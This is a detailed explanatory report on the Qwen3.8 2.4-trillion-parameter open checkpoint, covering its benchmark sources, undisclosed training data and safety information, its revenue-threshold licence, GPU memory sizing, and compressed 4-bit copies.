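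All of these results are for the hosted model. Artificial Analysis lists scores under the open checkpoint's name, but they may not come from the published files. Its comparison page, *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, gives the model 40 on the Intelligence Index, against 32 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 42% on Humanity's Last Exam, close to the 43.6 that Qwen published. The page lists text as the only input, which matches the download, but the context length of 984,000 tokens matches the hosted product, and the price is Alibaba's. The main page for the open checkpoint gives a context length of 262,000 tokens and no index score, and its speed and price figures come from Alibaba's API. Artificial Analysis most likely tested a model on Alibaba's servers, and it is unclear whether that model used the published weights.

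The open checkpoint's score of 40 can't be compared with the hosted model's 58 from August, because Artificial Analysis replaced some of the tests in the index with harder ones in between. It later replaced more of them. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September snapshot, a slightly improved model, a score of 34, which can't be compared with either earlier score.

Engineers at vLLM and LMSYS ran the published weights but mainly measured speed. LMSYS also trained the model briefly on school maths problems and saw its score rise, which showed that the training software worked. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would run the same questions through the download and Alibaba's API.

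### What Alibaba has not disclosed

The Hugging Face page is a model card, the standard description that accompanies a model, although *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* wrote in August that Alibaba had published neither a model card nor a technical report. The page describes the architecture and benchmarks in detail, but Qwen does not say there what data it trained the model on, how much it used, or when the data ends.

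That end date, the knowledge cutoff, matters to ordinary users. Someone who asks about a tax rule that changed in spring 2026 can't tell from the card whether the model could have learned about the change. The missing information about the data also makes the benchmark scores harder to trust, since outsiders can't check whether the training data included the questions or close copies of them.

Alibaba has said more about the reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. It varied the length of the tasks, from short jobs to several days' work, and the complexity of the files and the harness. The reward system ran code, judged text and images against written criteria, and used other AI agents to inspect results. As Alibaba added training environments, the model's average score on more than ten benchmarks rose from 0.474 to 0.725.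 The Decoder noted that the score peaked at about 4,000 environments and then dipped slightly. Other developers can learn the general approach from this, but to repeat it they would need the tasks and the amount of computing used.

Qwen does not seem to have published a technical report as of early December 2026. Its GitHub repository lists the launch blog post as the citation for Qwen3.8. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), which came out in August, covers the Next design rather than the 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

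The card has no safety section either. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a checklist for such a section. It includes how often attempts to get around the model's refusals succeed, how much effort they take, and whether the developer repeated its safety tests after the later stages of training. It also covers medical advice, child safety and bias. Qwen's card reports none of this. The closest it comes is a score of 60.2 on HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, but a good score there doesn't show whether the model would refuse to help someone make a poison.

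No outside body is known to have evaluated the safety of the open checkpoint, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, though a government institute may have done so without publishing the results. Its ability to help with cyberattacks or other dangerous work is therefore largely unknown. By contrast, independent testers had assessed Kimi K3's hacking ability by early August, and The Decoder reported that the model fell well short of the best Western ones.

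Alibaba did announce safeguards against dangerous uses when it launched Qwen4-Max in November, according to Radar Digital's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with 2.4 trillion parameters* (2026). Alibaba can tighten the safeguards on a hosted model whenever it finds a weakness, but not on weights people have already downloaded. Anyone with enough hardware can train those weights further to remove their refusals.

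## The licence and its revenue thresholds

Anyone may download the open checkpoint and use it commercially without paying Alibaba, but larger businesses face two conditions. Very large products that use the model must display its name. Companies that sell access to the model, or sell certain AI assistants that run on it, need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million in a year. Alibaba wrote the Qwen3.8-Max License specifically for this model, and Qwen directs users to the copy that comes with the weights.

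### How the terms emerged

Alibaba promised the weights before it had announced the licence terms. *Qwen3.8-Max: a 2.4-trillion MoE and the benchmarks it claims* noted on 3 August, the day of the API launch, that the licence was still undefined. Four days later, Reuters reported that Alibaba planned to ask for a share of the revenue that other companies made from the model but had not yet decided on a rate.

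Moonshot had already done something similar with Kimi K3, so the headline *Alibaba pioneers revenue share on open weight models*, from the technology news site Forkast, gave Alibaba too much credit, though the article did name Moonshot as the other company taking this approach. K3's licence has a threshold of $20 million, and Moonshot reportedly asks companies above it for up to 30% of their revenue. If that applies to everything a host charges for K3, the host keeps as little as $70 of every $100 and has to pay for its GPUs out of that.

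Alibaba's licence, released with the weights on 12 August, set the revenue threshold at $50 million, two and a half times Moonshot's figure. The published accounts of the licence give no percentage. Alibaba presumably negotiates the price with each company that needs a separate licence, so a company approaching the threshold can't work out in advance what it will owe.

### What the licence permits and requires

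The basic permissions in the Qwen3.8-Max License probably resemble those of the MIT License. The MIT License lets people use, change, share and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice, and it protects the author from liability. Qwen used similar wording in its next licence, the Qwen Community License 1.0 for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The Qwen3.8-Max License adds two conditions for larger businesses.

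The first duty, to display the model's name, applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue ($240 million a year). A shopping app that uses the model to answer questions and has 150 million monthly users would have to show the name, but Alibaba would not charge it anything.

The second condition is the separate licence. According to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026), it applies to a "model as a service" or "AI work assistant" business whose aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million during any consecutive 12-month period. A host that earned $28 million in the second half of one year and $26 million in the first half of the next would therefore pass the threshold, even if it earned less than $50 million in each calendar year.

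"Aggregate revenue" most naturally means all of a business's revenue, not only its income from this model. Baseten, a company that hosts models, summarises the rule similarly for its customers, saying it applies to "high-revenue" providers with more than $50 million a year. On this reading, a host with $60 million in total revenue needs a separate licence even if only $1 million of it comes from Qwen3.8.

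It's unclear from the accounts of the licence whether a company also has to count the revenue of its parent and sister companies. Under the Community License, a company needs permission if "any of its affiliates" is in one of the two businesses. If the Max licence works the same way, a large cloud company can't avoid the rule by hosting the model through a small subsidiary.

Companies can use the model internally without a separate licence, whatever their revenue. The licence contains no explicit geographic restrictions, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026), although some developers had speculated that it would include some. Sanctions, export controls and other national laws still apply.

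Developers may fine-tune the model and publish the result, but the conditions probably still apply, because the Community License, at least, covers "derivative works" as well as the original. NVIDIA (2026) published a compressed copy of the open checkpoint that could confuse people, because it lists NVIDIA's own Open Model Agreement as the governing terms and refers to Qwen's model for additional information. NVIDIA can't waive Alibaba's conditions without Alibaba's agreement, so a large host that gets the files from NVIDIA may still need a licence from Alibaba.

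### The two kinds of business

Much depends on what counts as "model as a service" and as an "AI work assistant". The Community License defines both terms. It does not cover the open checkpoint, whose licence uses the same terms but may word the definitions differently. The Community License's exceptions do fit eWeek's description of the Max licence, which excludes some single-purpose tools and some tools unrelated to productivity.

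The Community License defines "model as a service" as giving someone else access to a language model, or to fine-tuning, along with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". An ordinary API meets this definition because customers write their own prompts and choose their own settings. Merely passing requests on to a model that another company hosts doesn't count, so a marketplace such as OpenRouter would fall outside the definition when it does this.

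Forkast describes the definition in the Max licence differently, as covering services in which the provider controls the inputs or parameters. This is probably a mistake. That definition would cover almost any company that puts a chatbot on its website, since such companies usually write the instructions and choose the settings. It would also leave out hosts that let customers decide everything.

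The Community License defines an AI work assistant as an independent product designed mainly for AI-assisted coding or office productivity, with Alibaba's own Qoder and QwenWork as examples. The definition excludes single-purpose tools, such as a translator, and assistants for other fields, such as the shopping assistant on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace. It also excludes an assistant that is only one feature of a product with a different main purpose.

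That last exception is clear for a travel app with a built-in assistant but ambiguous for a word processor, whose main purpose is office productivity, though not necessarily "AI-assisted" office productivity. A company selling a word processor would want Alibaba to clarify this before adding the model.

### Four users

If the Max licence defines the two businesses in the same way, a university can run the model for teaching and research, fine-tune it and publish the new weights without a separate licence. It might need one to sell API access to outside companies, because that is model as a service and many universities have total revenue well above $50 million, even if they would earn very little from the API.

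A bank that uses the model to help its staff summarise loan applications doesn't need a separate licence either, even if its revenue is in the billions. Its use is internal, and it isn't in either of the two businesses. A chatbot for the bank's customers would not count as internal use under the Community License, because outsiders could see the model's output. The bank still wouldn't need a separate licence for it, because the chatbot is an assistant for banking and not for coding or office work.

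A start-up that hosts the model and has $10 million in annual revenue is in the model-as-a-service business, but it is far below the revenue threshold, so it can sell access and keep all the proceeds. If its annual revenue grows to $50 million, or if a large cloud company buys it, it will probably have to negotiate with Alibaba.

A large cloud company needs a separate licence before it sells access to the model. Its own programmers can use the model without one under the exemption for internal use, which mainly benefits companies like this because most others don't need it. The company might also be able to rent out servers on which customers install and run the model themselves, but the definition in the Community License doesn't directly address this arrangement.

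### Terms for other models

Alibaba's licences for the three open Qwen3.8 models differ a lot, and not in order of size:

| Model | Licence | When a company selling access needs a separate agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Qwen3.8-Max License | Above $50 million in revenue in any 12 consecutive months |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen Community License 1.0 | Before any commercial use |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Apache 2.0 | Never |
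| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own licence | Above $20 million in revenue |

Apache 2.0 lets a company of any size host Qwen3.8-27B, build a coding assistant on it and sell either one. The company has to pass on a copy of the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files it has changed. The licence also grants users rights to any patents the contributors hold on their contributions, which the MIT License doesn't do explicitly.

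The terms for Flash-Next are the strictest of the three Qwen licences. The revenue thresholds for having to display the name are the same as for the open checkpoint, but there is no $50 million allowance. The start-up with $10 million in revenue can sell access to Alibaba's 2.4-trillion-parameter model without permission, but needs permission to sell access to Flash-Next, which has 125 billion parameters. Alibaba may have been more worried about competition over the smaller model because many more companies have the hardware to host it.

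Alibaba Cloud has used custom terms for Qwen before. Its *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covered some models in 2024, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, classes it as "Proprietary Free". Forkast wrote that Alibaba had abandoned the Apache 2.0 licence of earlier releases. Most of the recent releases before Qwen3.8-Max did use that licence, but some of the 2024 models did not.

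Meta's Llama licence has a similar limit, at 700 million monthly users. Forkast contrasted this with Alibaba's plan and with DeepSeek's licence, which is royalty-free and irrevocable. Meta's limit affects only a few of the world's largest technology companies, while a $50 million revenue threshold affects far smaller ones, but only in the two businesses that Alibaba singled out.

### Whether it is open source

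On the download page, Alibaba calls the publication of the weights an "open release" and Qwen an "open-model family". But according to eWeek, Alibaba also describes Qwen as the world's most-downloaded "open-source model family". Several news outlets reported that Alibaba was open-sourcing the Max model.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organisation that approves software licences, would not accept the Qwen3.8-Max License as open source. Its Open Source Definition, which dates from 1998, rules out licences that discriminate against groups of people or fields of activity, and the Qwen licence treats hosting companies and makers of work assistants differently from everyone else. The requirement to display the model's name is less of a problem, since the organisation has approved the Common Public Attribution License, which has a comparable requirement.

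In October 2024 the organisation published a separate definition for AI, which requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The Qwen3.8-Max licence, however, requires hosts with revenue above $50 million to ask permission.

The definition also requires the developer to release its training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Without that information, the open checkpoint would not meet the definition even under Apache 2.0. For the same reason, a standard licence alone does not make Qwen3.8-27B open-source AI under this definition. Some developers consider the definition too strict and call a model open source if its weights have an approved licence, but the open checkpoint doesn't meet that standard either.

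The open-source label can have legal consequences in the European Union, whose AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some documentation requirements. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it requires users to buy separate commercial licences for specific uses. This is probably why Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, considered Flash-Next's licence more important under the Act than the model's design.

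For the open checkpoint, the licence probably makes less difference. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, so a model with 95 billion active parameters reaches the limit after about 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained the much smaller Qwen3 models of 2025 on 36 trillion. If it used as many tokens for Qwen3.8-Max, the model is well over the limit, and Alibaba could not claim the exemption under any licence. Flash-Next, with 6 billion active parameters, would be far below it.

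### Arguments over charging hosts

The argument for charging large hosts is that they could otherwise undercut Alibaba. Alibaba paid to develop the model, while a rival that downloads it has to pay only for the machines that run it, so the rival could charge less and still make a profit. If enough customers moved to such hosts, Alibaba would have less money for the next model and less reason to publish it.

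Most users pay nothing under the licence, including researchers, companies that run the model for themselves and small hosts. Large cloud companies also gain, because they can now host the model under published conditions. In May, they could not host Qwen3.7-Max on any published terms.

Critics instead compare the licence with Apache 2.0. Forkast called the release "a calculated exercise in platform capture", in which Alibaba gives away the weights to attract developers and then controls any company that tries to build a competing service. eWeek similarly argued that, with the two August releases together, "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll", because developers start with the free 27-billion-parameter model, move up to the larger one as they grow, and then have to choose between using Alibaba's API and negotiating with Alibaba.

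That criticism is exaggerated. A bank, a retailer or a games company doesn't need a separate licence, however successful it becomes, unless it starts selling access to the model or a work assistant. The criticism is stronger for companies that do sell these, because they need permission from a direct competitor, which could refuse or set a price that makes it impossible to compete.

The rule on work assistants is also harder to defend than the rule on hosting. A host sells the model more or less unchanged, so there is a good argument that it should contribute to the cost of making it. A company that builds a coding assistant adds much more of its own work. It also competes with Qoder and QwenWork, and the rule gives Alibaba a say over how large such a competitor can grow while using its model.

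Customers may pay part of the cost, because a host that owes Alibaba a share of its revenue has less room to cut prices. Small hosts don't have this problem, but a model with 2.4 trillion parameters needs so much hardware that many of the companies able to serve it cheaply are likely to be large. Moonshot's revenue share may be one reason most hosts of Kimi K3 charged the same as Moonshot in July, though they may also have had high costs or seen no need to charge less while demand was strong.

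Forkast noted that a company that doesn't like Alibaba's price can switch to another model. Switching is fairly easy for a host, which can offer its customers DeepSeek's models instead. It is harder for a company that has fine-tuned the open checkpoint on its own data to build a coding assistant, because it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on another model and retest its product.

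## How much memory the model needs

The open checkpoint has 2.4 trillion parameters, so its weights take up 4.8 TB in BF16 (two bytes per parameter), 2.4 TB in FP8 (one byte) and 1.2 TB in a 4-bit format (half a byte). The machine also needs memory for each text it is processing, and longer texts need more. These two memory requirements determine how many GPUs an operator has to buy or rent and how many people can use the model at once.

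### Why all the experts have to be in memory

The model needs enough memory for all its experts, because different tokens use different ones. If the routers chose evenly, 100 tokens would use 86% of a layer's 512 experts and 300 tokens would use nearly all of them. A busy server processes 300 tokens in well under a second. The 95 billion parameters that process one token would take up only 95 GB in FP8, which fits on a single B300 GPU. NVIDIA wrote in its announcement that the cost of serving the model follows the number of parameters used per token, which is true of the arithmetic but not of the memory.

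An operator could keep the experts on a disk and fetch them when needed, but this would be too slow for a commercial service. The 920 experts that the routers select for one token take up about 46 GB in FP8, and a fast solid-state drive reads around 10 GB per second. At that speed, a 2,000-token summary of a contract would take more than two and a half hours. Reusing experts from one token to the next would shorten this, but not by enough.

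### File sizes and GPU counts

vLLM's guide gives file sizes in tebibytes (TiB). A tebibyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, about 10% more than a terabyte (TB), which is a trillion bytes. The table shows both, with the number of GPUs that vLLM recommends:

| Version | TiB | TB | B300 | GB300 | MI355X | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 4.45 | 4.89 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| FP8 | 2.27 | 2.50 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
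| MXFP4 | 1.45 | 1.59 | – | – | 8 | 16 |
| NVFP4 | 1.32 | 1.45 | 8 | 8 | – | 16 |

The MI355X is an AMD chip and the others are NVIDIA's. MXFP4 and NVFP4 are 4-bit formats. The weight files in these formats are larger than 1.2 TB partly because some layers stay at higher precision. SGLang's guide restricts NVFP4 to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300 and GB300 but not the older H200.

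vLLM appears to calculate the GPU counts by adding about 20% to the file size for working space, dividing by the memory of one GPU and rounding up. With the working space included, the BF16 files need 5,871 GB.

### Why FP8 doesn't fit on one server

Eight B300s with 288 GB each have 2.30 TB of memory. SGLang's guide lists the FP8 weights at about 2.4 TB and says they miss fitting "by a hair", but the files are 2.50 TB, about 190 GB too big even if the operator leaves no memory for users' texts.

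The files need 2.50 TB (2.27 TiB), but an eight-GPU B300 server has only 2.30 TB (2.10 TiB). Confusing terabytes with tebibytes can make the files seem to fit, because 2.27 is less than 2.30. The published specifications make this mistake easy. NVIDIA gives the server's total GPU memory as 2.1 TB. HKU SPACE's *Deploying Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod with vLLM*, a copy of a guide by Amazon's engineers, lists 288 GB per GPU and 2.1 TB in total for the same eight chips, which can both be right only if the total is in tebibytes. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* gives 268 GB of "usable" memory per GPU, as does vLLM's table. This is probably the full 288 GB, measured in gibibytes (2³⁰ bytes).

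Newer hardware will solve this for some operators. AMD's MI455X has 432 GB of memory, according to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, so eight of them have 3.46 TB, enough for the FP8 files and vLLM's allowance for working space. NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, stays at 288 GB per GPU, so the FP8 files still won't fit on eight.

### Why the counts are rounded up

By vLLM's sizing, 12 B300s would have enough memory for the FP8 version, but the table lists 16. B300s come in servers of eight, so an operator needs two servers anyway. GB300s come in trays of four, and three trays would have enough memory, but tensor parallelism makes a fourth necessary. It splits every layer across all the GPUs and gives each one the same number of attention heads. The full-attention layers have 64 heads, which can be divided evenly among 16 GPUs, with four each, but not among 12. vLLM therefore allows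 groups of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 GPUs.

Three H200 servers, with 24 GPUs in total, would hold the FP8 version, but the next permitted group size is 32. Running it on older chips takes even more GPUs. Hyperstack, a cloud company, used 64 NVIDIA H100s for FP8. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 32 of them would have only 60 GB left after loading the weights, less than 2 GB per GPU.

The rounding can also mean that a smaller file doesn't reduce the number of GPUs listed. Red Hat published a 1.04 TiB version of the NVFP4 files with some of the experts removed. Six B300s would hold it, but 64 isn't divisible by six, so vLLM still lists eight.

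Operators can avoid some of the rounding with pipeline parallelism, which gives each group of GPUs different layers instead of a share of every layer. On 13 August, vLLM's engineers ran the FP8 version on twelve GB300s in three groups of four. They recommend this only as a fallback, because the alternatives are faster for operators with a suitable number of GPUs.

The choice between these methods also explains why vLLM and SGLang give different GPU counts for BF16. vLLM's 24 GPUs have enough memory, but 64 isn't divisible by 24, so an operator would have to split the layers among smaller groups. SGLang's only BF16 recipe puts 32 GB300s in a single group, which works because fast links connect all the GPUs in a GB300 rack. SGLang's developers had not finished testing that recipe.

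Sixteen GPUs are too few for BF16 under either method, since 16 chips with 288 GB each have 4.61 TB in total and the files take up 4.89 TB. The sample command at the top of vLLM's guide nevertheless starts the BF16 version on 16 GPUs. That command would run out of memory on any of the chips in the table.

Most operators have little reason to choose BF16 over FP8. vLLM's launch post gives a minimum of two B300 or MI355X servers, or one for the 4-bit copies. According to AMD (2026), FP8 requires two servers on its older MI300X.

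A server needs memory for users' requests as well as for the weights. According to SGLang's guide, the NVFP4 version would fit on a single server with eight B200s, the B300's predecessor, but would leave only about 25 GB per GPU. SGLang's developers considered this too little and spread the model over two servers.

### What each request adds

LMSYS lists three things that the engine has to keep for each request (one user's prompt and the answer the model is writing): the KV cache for the full-attention layers, the tables for the GDN layers, and the last few tokens for the GDN layers' short convolutions. The convolutions need very little memory compared with the other two. The sizes below are calculated from the dimensions on Qwen's Hugging Face page, not measured.

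For each token in the text, each of the 23 full-attention layers stores a key and a value for four heads, and each key or value is a list of 256 numbers:

23 × 2 × 4 × 256 = 47,104 numbers per token

In FP8, each number in the KV cache takes one byte. The cache therefore takes up 471 MB for a 10,000-token contract, 12.3 GB for a text of 262,144 tokens (the native context length), and 47.6 GB at the extended limit of 1,010,000 tokens. These figures double if the operator keeps the cache in BF16.

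The cache is already much smaller than in a conventional design. The 64 attention heads share four sets of keys and values, which makes the cache 16 times smaller than if each head had its own. Using full attention in only a quarter of the layers makes it another four times smaller. Without these two features, one request of 262,144 tokens would need 790 GB, a third of the memory in a server with eight B300s.

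Each of the 69 GDN layers keeps 128 tables of 128 by 128 numbers:

69 × 128 × 128 × 128 ≈ 145 million numbers per request

In BF16, the 69 GDN layers need 289 MB per request regardless of its length, as much as the KV cache for 6,144 tokens. With full attention, these layers would need 141 KB per token, so GDN saves memory on any text longer than 2,048 tokens.

Only the GDN layers use a bounded amount of memory as the context grows, although NVIDIA's announcement and the Amazon guide both describe the whole model's memory use as "bounded" up to a million tokens. The KV cache keeps growing, and at a million tokens it is more than 160 times as large as the GDN state. The total size of the GDN state also grows with the number of requests, because each one adds a 289 MB copy. The "fixed" 50 to 100 GB that the Amazon guide budgets for this state is enough for roughly 170 to 350 copies.

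### Why the GDN state can run out first

SGLang's guide calls GDN state "the scarce resource, not KV", even though a long text needs 12.3 GB of KV cache and only 289 MB of GDN state. One reason is that the engine usually keeps several copies of the state for each request.

The engine needs the copies for prefix caching, which saves it from processing the same text twice. The KV cache has a separate entry for each token, so when a user asks a second question about a contract, the engine can keep the entries for the contract and drop those for the first question. A GDN table has no such entries, and as PyTorch's *Hybrid Models Meet SGLang* (2025) explains, the engine can't roll it back to an earlier point in the text. The engine has to save a copy of the table at that point, then make another copy for the new request to change.

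By default, SGLang reserves five slots for each request to this model, each big enough for one copy of the GDN state. A simpler caching method needs three, and a request needs only one with prefix caching off. Five slots take up 1.45 GB, as much as the KV cache for 30,720 tokens. The GDN state therefore needs more memory than the KV cache for a typical chat or a 10,000-token contract. For a text of 262,144 tokens, the KV cache is more than eight times as large as the five slots, so the guide's description doesn't fit very long texts.

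According to PyTorch, SGLang divides memory into two pools, one for GDN state and one for the KV cache, and normally fixes their sizes when the engine starts. If the state pool is full, new requests have to wait even when the KV cache has room.

Helix's *We Doubled Our Inference Throughput by Reading a Log Line* (2026) describes how state slots limited the number of requests that the smaller Qwen3.8-27B could handle at once. Helix ran eight copies of SGLang, one per GPU, and sent them up to 256 simultaneous requests in total. Each copy had 62 state slots and used five per request, so it could handle only 12 requests at a time. Together the eight copies ran 96 requests while the others waited.

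Helix first tried raising the number of slots to 128 on one GPU. This let the GPU handle 25 requests but shrank its KV cache from about 349,000 tokens to 45,000, too small for even one of the company's long coding sessions. Storing the state in 16 bits per number instead allowed the same 25 requests and shrank the KV cache by less than 2%. Lower precision could have made the model lose details from early in a text, so Helix hid five facts in a prompt of 199,482 tokens. The model found all five at either precision.

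People running the open checkpoint on NVIDIA's newest chips can't expect the same gain, because SGLang's settings for those chips already store the state in 16 bits. The 289 MB figure includes this saving.

Multi-token prediction can need still more copies of the GDN tables, because the engine has to restore them to their earlier state when the main model rejects a drafted token. SGLang's guide gives a snapshot size of 64 KiB per layer and head, which implies 32 bits per number. Across the whole model, a snapshot takes 579 MB, and checking three drafted tokens takes four snapshots, or 2.3 GB per request. SGLang also offers ReplaySSM, an option that saves only the keys, values and other inputs for each drafted token and recalculates the tables from them. It needs roughly a hundredth of the memory and gives exactly the same result.

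### What a long context costs

vLLM's engineers measured how the context length affects the number of requests that fit. They ran the NVFP4 version on eight GB300s, which left 70 GiB for the KV cache and GDN state. With a limit of 262,144 tokens per request, there was room for 25 requests. With a limit of 9,240 tokens, enough for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens and an answer of about 1,000, there was room for 506.

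The 70 GiB must be the amount on each GPU, although the guide doesn't say so. A total of 70 GiB would hold only six requests with 12.3 GB of KV cache each.

Even so, some of the eight GPUs' combined memory holds duplicate data. Each GPU has to hold at least one complete set of keys and values, and the model has only four sets. With eight GPUs, two hold copies of each set, so a request of 262,144 tokens takes 3.1 GB on every GPU, or 24.7 GB altogether. With 16 GPUs, four hold copies of each set. The engine doesn't have to duplicate the GDN tables, because it can give each of eight GPUs 16 of the 128 tables in a layer.

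The table shows how many requests should fit in 70 GiB per GPU on this basis, with an FP8 cache and GDN state in BF16:

| Tokens per request | KV cache, without duplicates | Requests with one state slot each | Requests with five state slots each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,240 | 0.4 GB | 518 | 259 |
| 32,768 | 1.5 GB | 178 | 132 |
| 131,072 | 6.2 GB | 47 | 43 |
| 262,144 | 12.3 GB | 24 | 23 |
| 1,010,000 | 47.6 GB | 6 | 6 |

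With one slot per request, the calculation gives 24 long requests or 518 short ones, close to vLLM's 25 and 506. Using five slots per request halves the number of short requests but barely changes the number of long ones. vLLM's number rose only 20-fold when the limit became 28 times shorter because each request needs its own GDN state, however short it is.

Lee, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decode Context Parallelism with vLLM for Long Context Workloads*, describe a way to avoid storing duplicate keys and values. Two GPUs that would otherwise hold the same keys and values each store those for a different half of the text. On eight GPUs, this would nearly double the number of long requests the open checkpoint could handle at once. But they list support for hybrid models, which mix full attention with designs such as GDN, as future work.

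An operator can save memory by lowering the maximum context length. The Amazon guide suggests 32,768 tokens for typical coding agents and 131,072 for analysing long documents. The 32,768-token setting leaves room for about seven times as many full-length requests as the native limit, so a company that hosts the model for others has a financial reason to offer less than the full context length. But that setting is far too short for the 262,144 tokens of reasoning that Qwen recommends allowing on long tasks.

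### Storage and loading

Before the model can run, the operator has to copy its files to a disk and load them into the GPUs. When several servers share the model, they all need access to the files. In NVIDIA's instructions for the FP8 version, the operator downloads them once to storage that all the servers can read.

vLLM's engineers took 545 seconds to load the NVFP4 version from shared storage. Changing how the engine read the files cut this to 306 seconds, or about 4.7 GB per second. The FP8 files would take almost nine minutes to load at that speed.

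The first start can take much longer because the engine also has to prepare the code that runs on the GPUs. NVIDIA advises allowing up to four hours for the first launch of the FP8 version. The Amazon guide gives an estimate of 15 to 30 minutes for the NVFP4 version, including the download, but downloading 1.45 TB in half an hour requires more than six gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, the download alone takes over three hours.

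Later starts are quicker if the files are already on the server's own disks, but they are still slow enough that a host has to start extra copies of the model before demand surges. If the only copy crashes, users may wait several minutes for it to reload while the operator pays for idle GPUs.

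## Compressed copies for smaller machines

On 12 August, the day Alibaba published the weights, other companies released smaller copies of them. The 4-bit copies are about 30% of the original's size, small enough for one server with eight B300s. The smallest copy is 8% of the original's size and can run on a workstation, but it probably loses a lot of quality.

### How rounding works

A 4-bit number has only 16 possible codes. In the NVFP4 and MXFP4 formats, these codes stand for 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and the same numbers with a minus sign. Most of a model's weights are far smaller than 1, so both formats divide the weights into blocks and store a scale for each block. The chip recovers a weight by multiplying its 4-bit value by the block's scale.

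Take four weights from a block whose largest weight is 0.060. A scale of 0.01 puts that weight at 6, the top of the range:

| Original weight | Divided by 0.01 | Nearest 4-bit value | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| −0.030 | −3.0 | −3 | −0.030 | 0 |
| 0.047 | 4.7 | 4 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| 0.060 | 6.0 | 6 | 0.060 | 0 |

The third weight has the biggest error because the format has no value between 4 and 6. The square root of the summed squared errors is 8.8% of the same figure for the weights. The Hugging Face user dudeman2512, who published three compressed copies of the open checkpoint, measured the error in the same way on a sample of its layers and got 2.6% for FP8, 9.5% for NVFP4 and 11.2% for int4, a 4-bit format with evenly spaced values. A rounding error does harm only when it changes which token the model writes, so these percentages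 don't translate directly into wrong answers.

One unusually large weight can reduce the precision of the other weights in its block. If the block above also contained a weight of 0.6, the scale would have to be 0.1, and 0.012 would round to zero. Smaller blocks limit this loss, and NVFP4 has 16 weights per block where MXFP4 has 32. MXFP4's scales also have to be powers of two, so the example's scale of 0.01 would have to be 1/128 or 1/64 instead.

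### Two formats for two makes of chip

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, such as the B300, can multiply NVFP4 numbers directly. *Efficiently Serving NVFP4 Models on AMD Instinct™ MI350X/MI355X Accelerators* (Zeng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) explains that AMD's MI350X and MI355X can do 4-bit arithmetic only in MXFP4. Zeng, Bao and colleagues built software that converts NVFP4 files to MXFP4 during loading. Owners of these chips can therefore use either kind of file, but the conversion rounds the weights a second time. vLLM also lists the NVFP4 version for NVIDIA's older H200, which has no 4-bit arithmetic. The engine has to expand the weights before multiplying them, so the NVFP4 version saves memory but not computation on that chip.

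Inferact, a company founded by vLLM's developers, made copies in both formats. It rounded each weight to the nearest value, without retraining. It also ran sample text through the model to find the usual range of the activations, the numbers that pass between layers, so the chip could round those to 4 bits as well. RadixArk, where SGLang's developers work, released an NVFP4 copy on the same day, according to LMSYS. According to SGLang's guide, Qwen made an MXFP4 copy with its experts in 4 bits and its other layers in FP8. AMD made a similar copy with the other layers in BF16. NVIDIA and Red Hat have also published NVFP4 copies, NVIDIA's on 27 August.

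Making a compressed copy takes far less hardware than running one, because the whole model doesn't have to be loaded at once. AMD's software converts it one file at a time, and dudeman2512 processed it one tensor at a time.

### Why a 4-bit copy needs 4.8 bits per parameter

Inferact's NVFP4 files take up 1.45 TB, or about 4.8 bits for each of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters. NVFP4 stores each weight in 4 bits and adds an 8-bit scale for each block of 16 weights, which brings the average to 4.5 bits. The rest comes from layers that Inferact left at higher precision. At 4.5 bits each, the 2.38 trillion parameters in the experts need 1.34 TB. The 44 billion parameters outside the experts need another 0.09 TB in BF16, for a total of 1.43 TB, close to the actual size.

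Compressing those other layers would save little, and the model uses them for every token, so any damage would affect all its output. dudeman2512 compressed them anyway and shrank the NVFP4 version by 5%, to 1.38 TB. MXFP4 needs only a quarter of a bit per weight for its scales, but Inferact's MXFP4 files total 1.59 TB, more than its NVFP4 files. Inferact presumably left more of the MXFP4 copy at higher precision.

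### Quality of the 4-bit copies

Inferact compared its NVFP4 copy with Alibaba's FP8 version on two sets of maths problems. GSM8K has 1,319 school-level word problems. AIME25 has 30 competition problems, and each version tried them three times. vLLM's launch post gives the results:

| Test | FP8 | NVFP4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, strict marking | 89.61% | 90.37% | 10 problems |
| GSM8K, flexible marking | 90.52% | 91.05% | 7 problems |
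| AIME25, average of all attempts | 87.78% | 92.22% | 4 attempts of 90 |
| AIME25, solved at least once | 93.33% | 96.67% | 1 problem |

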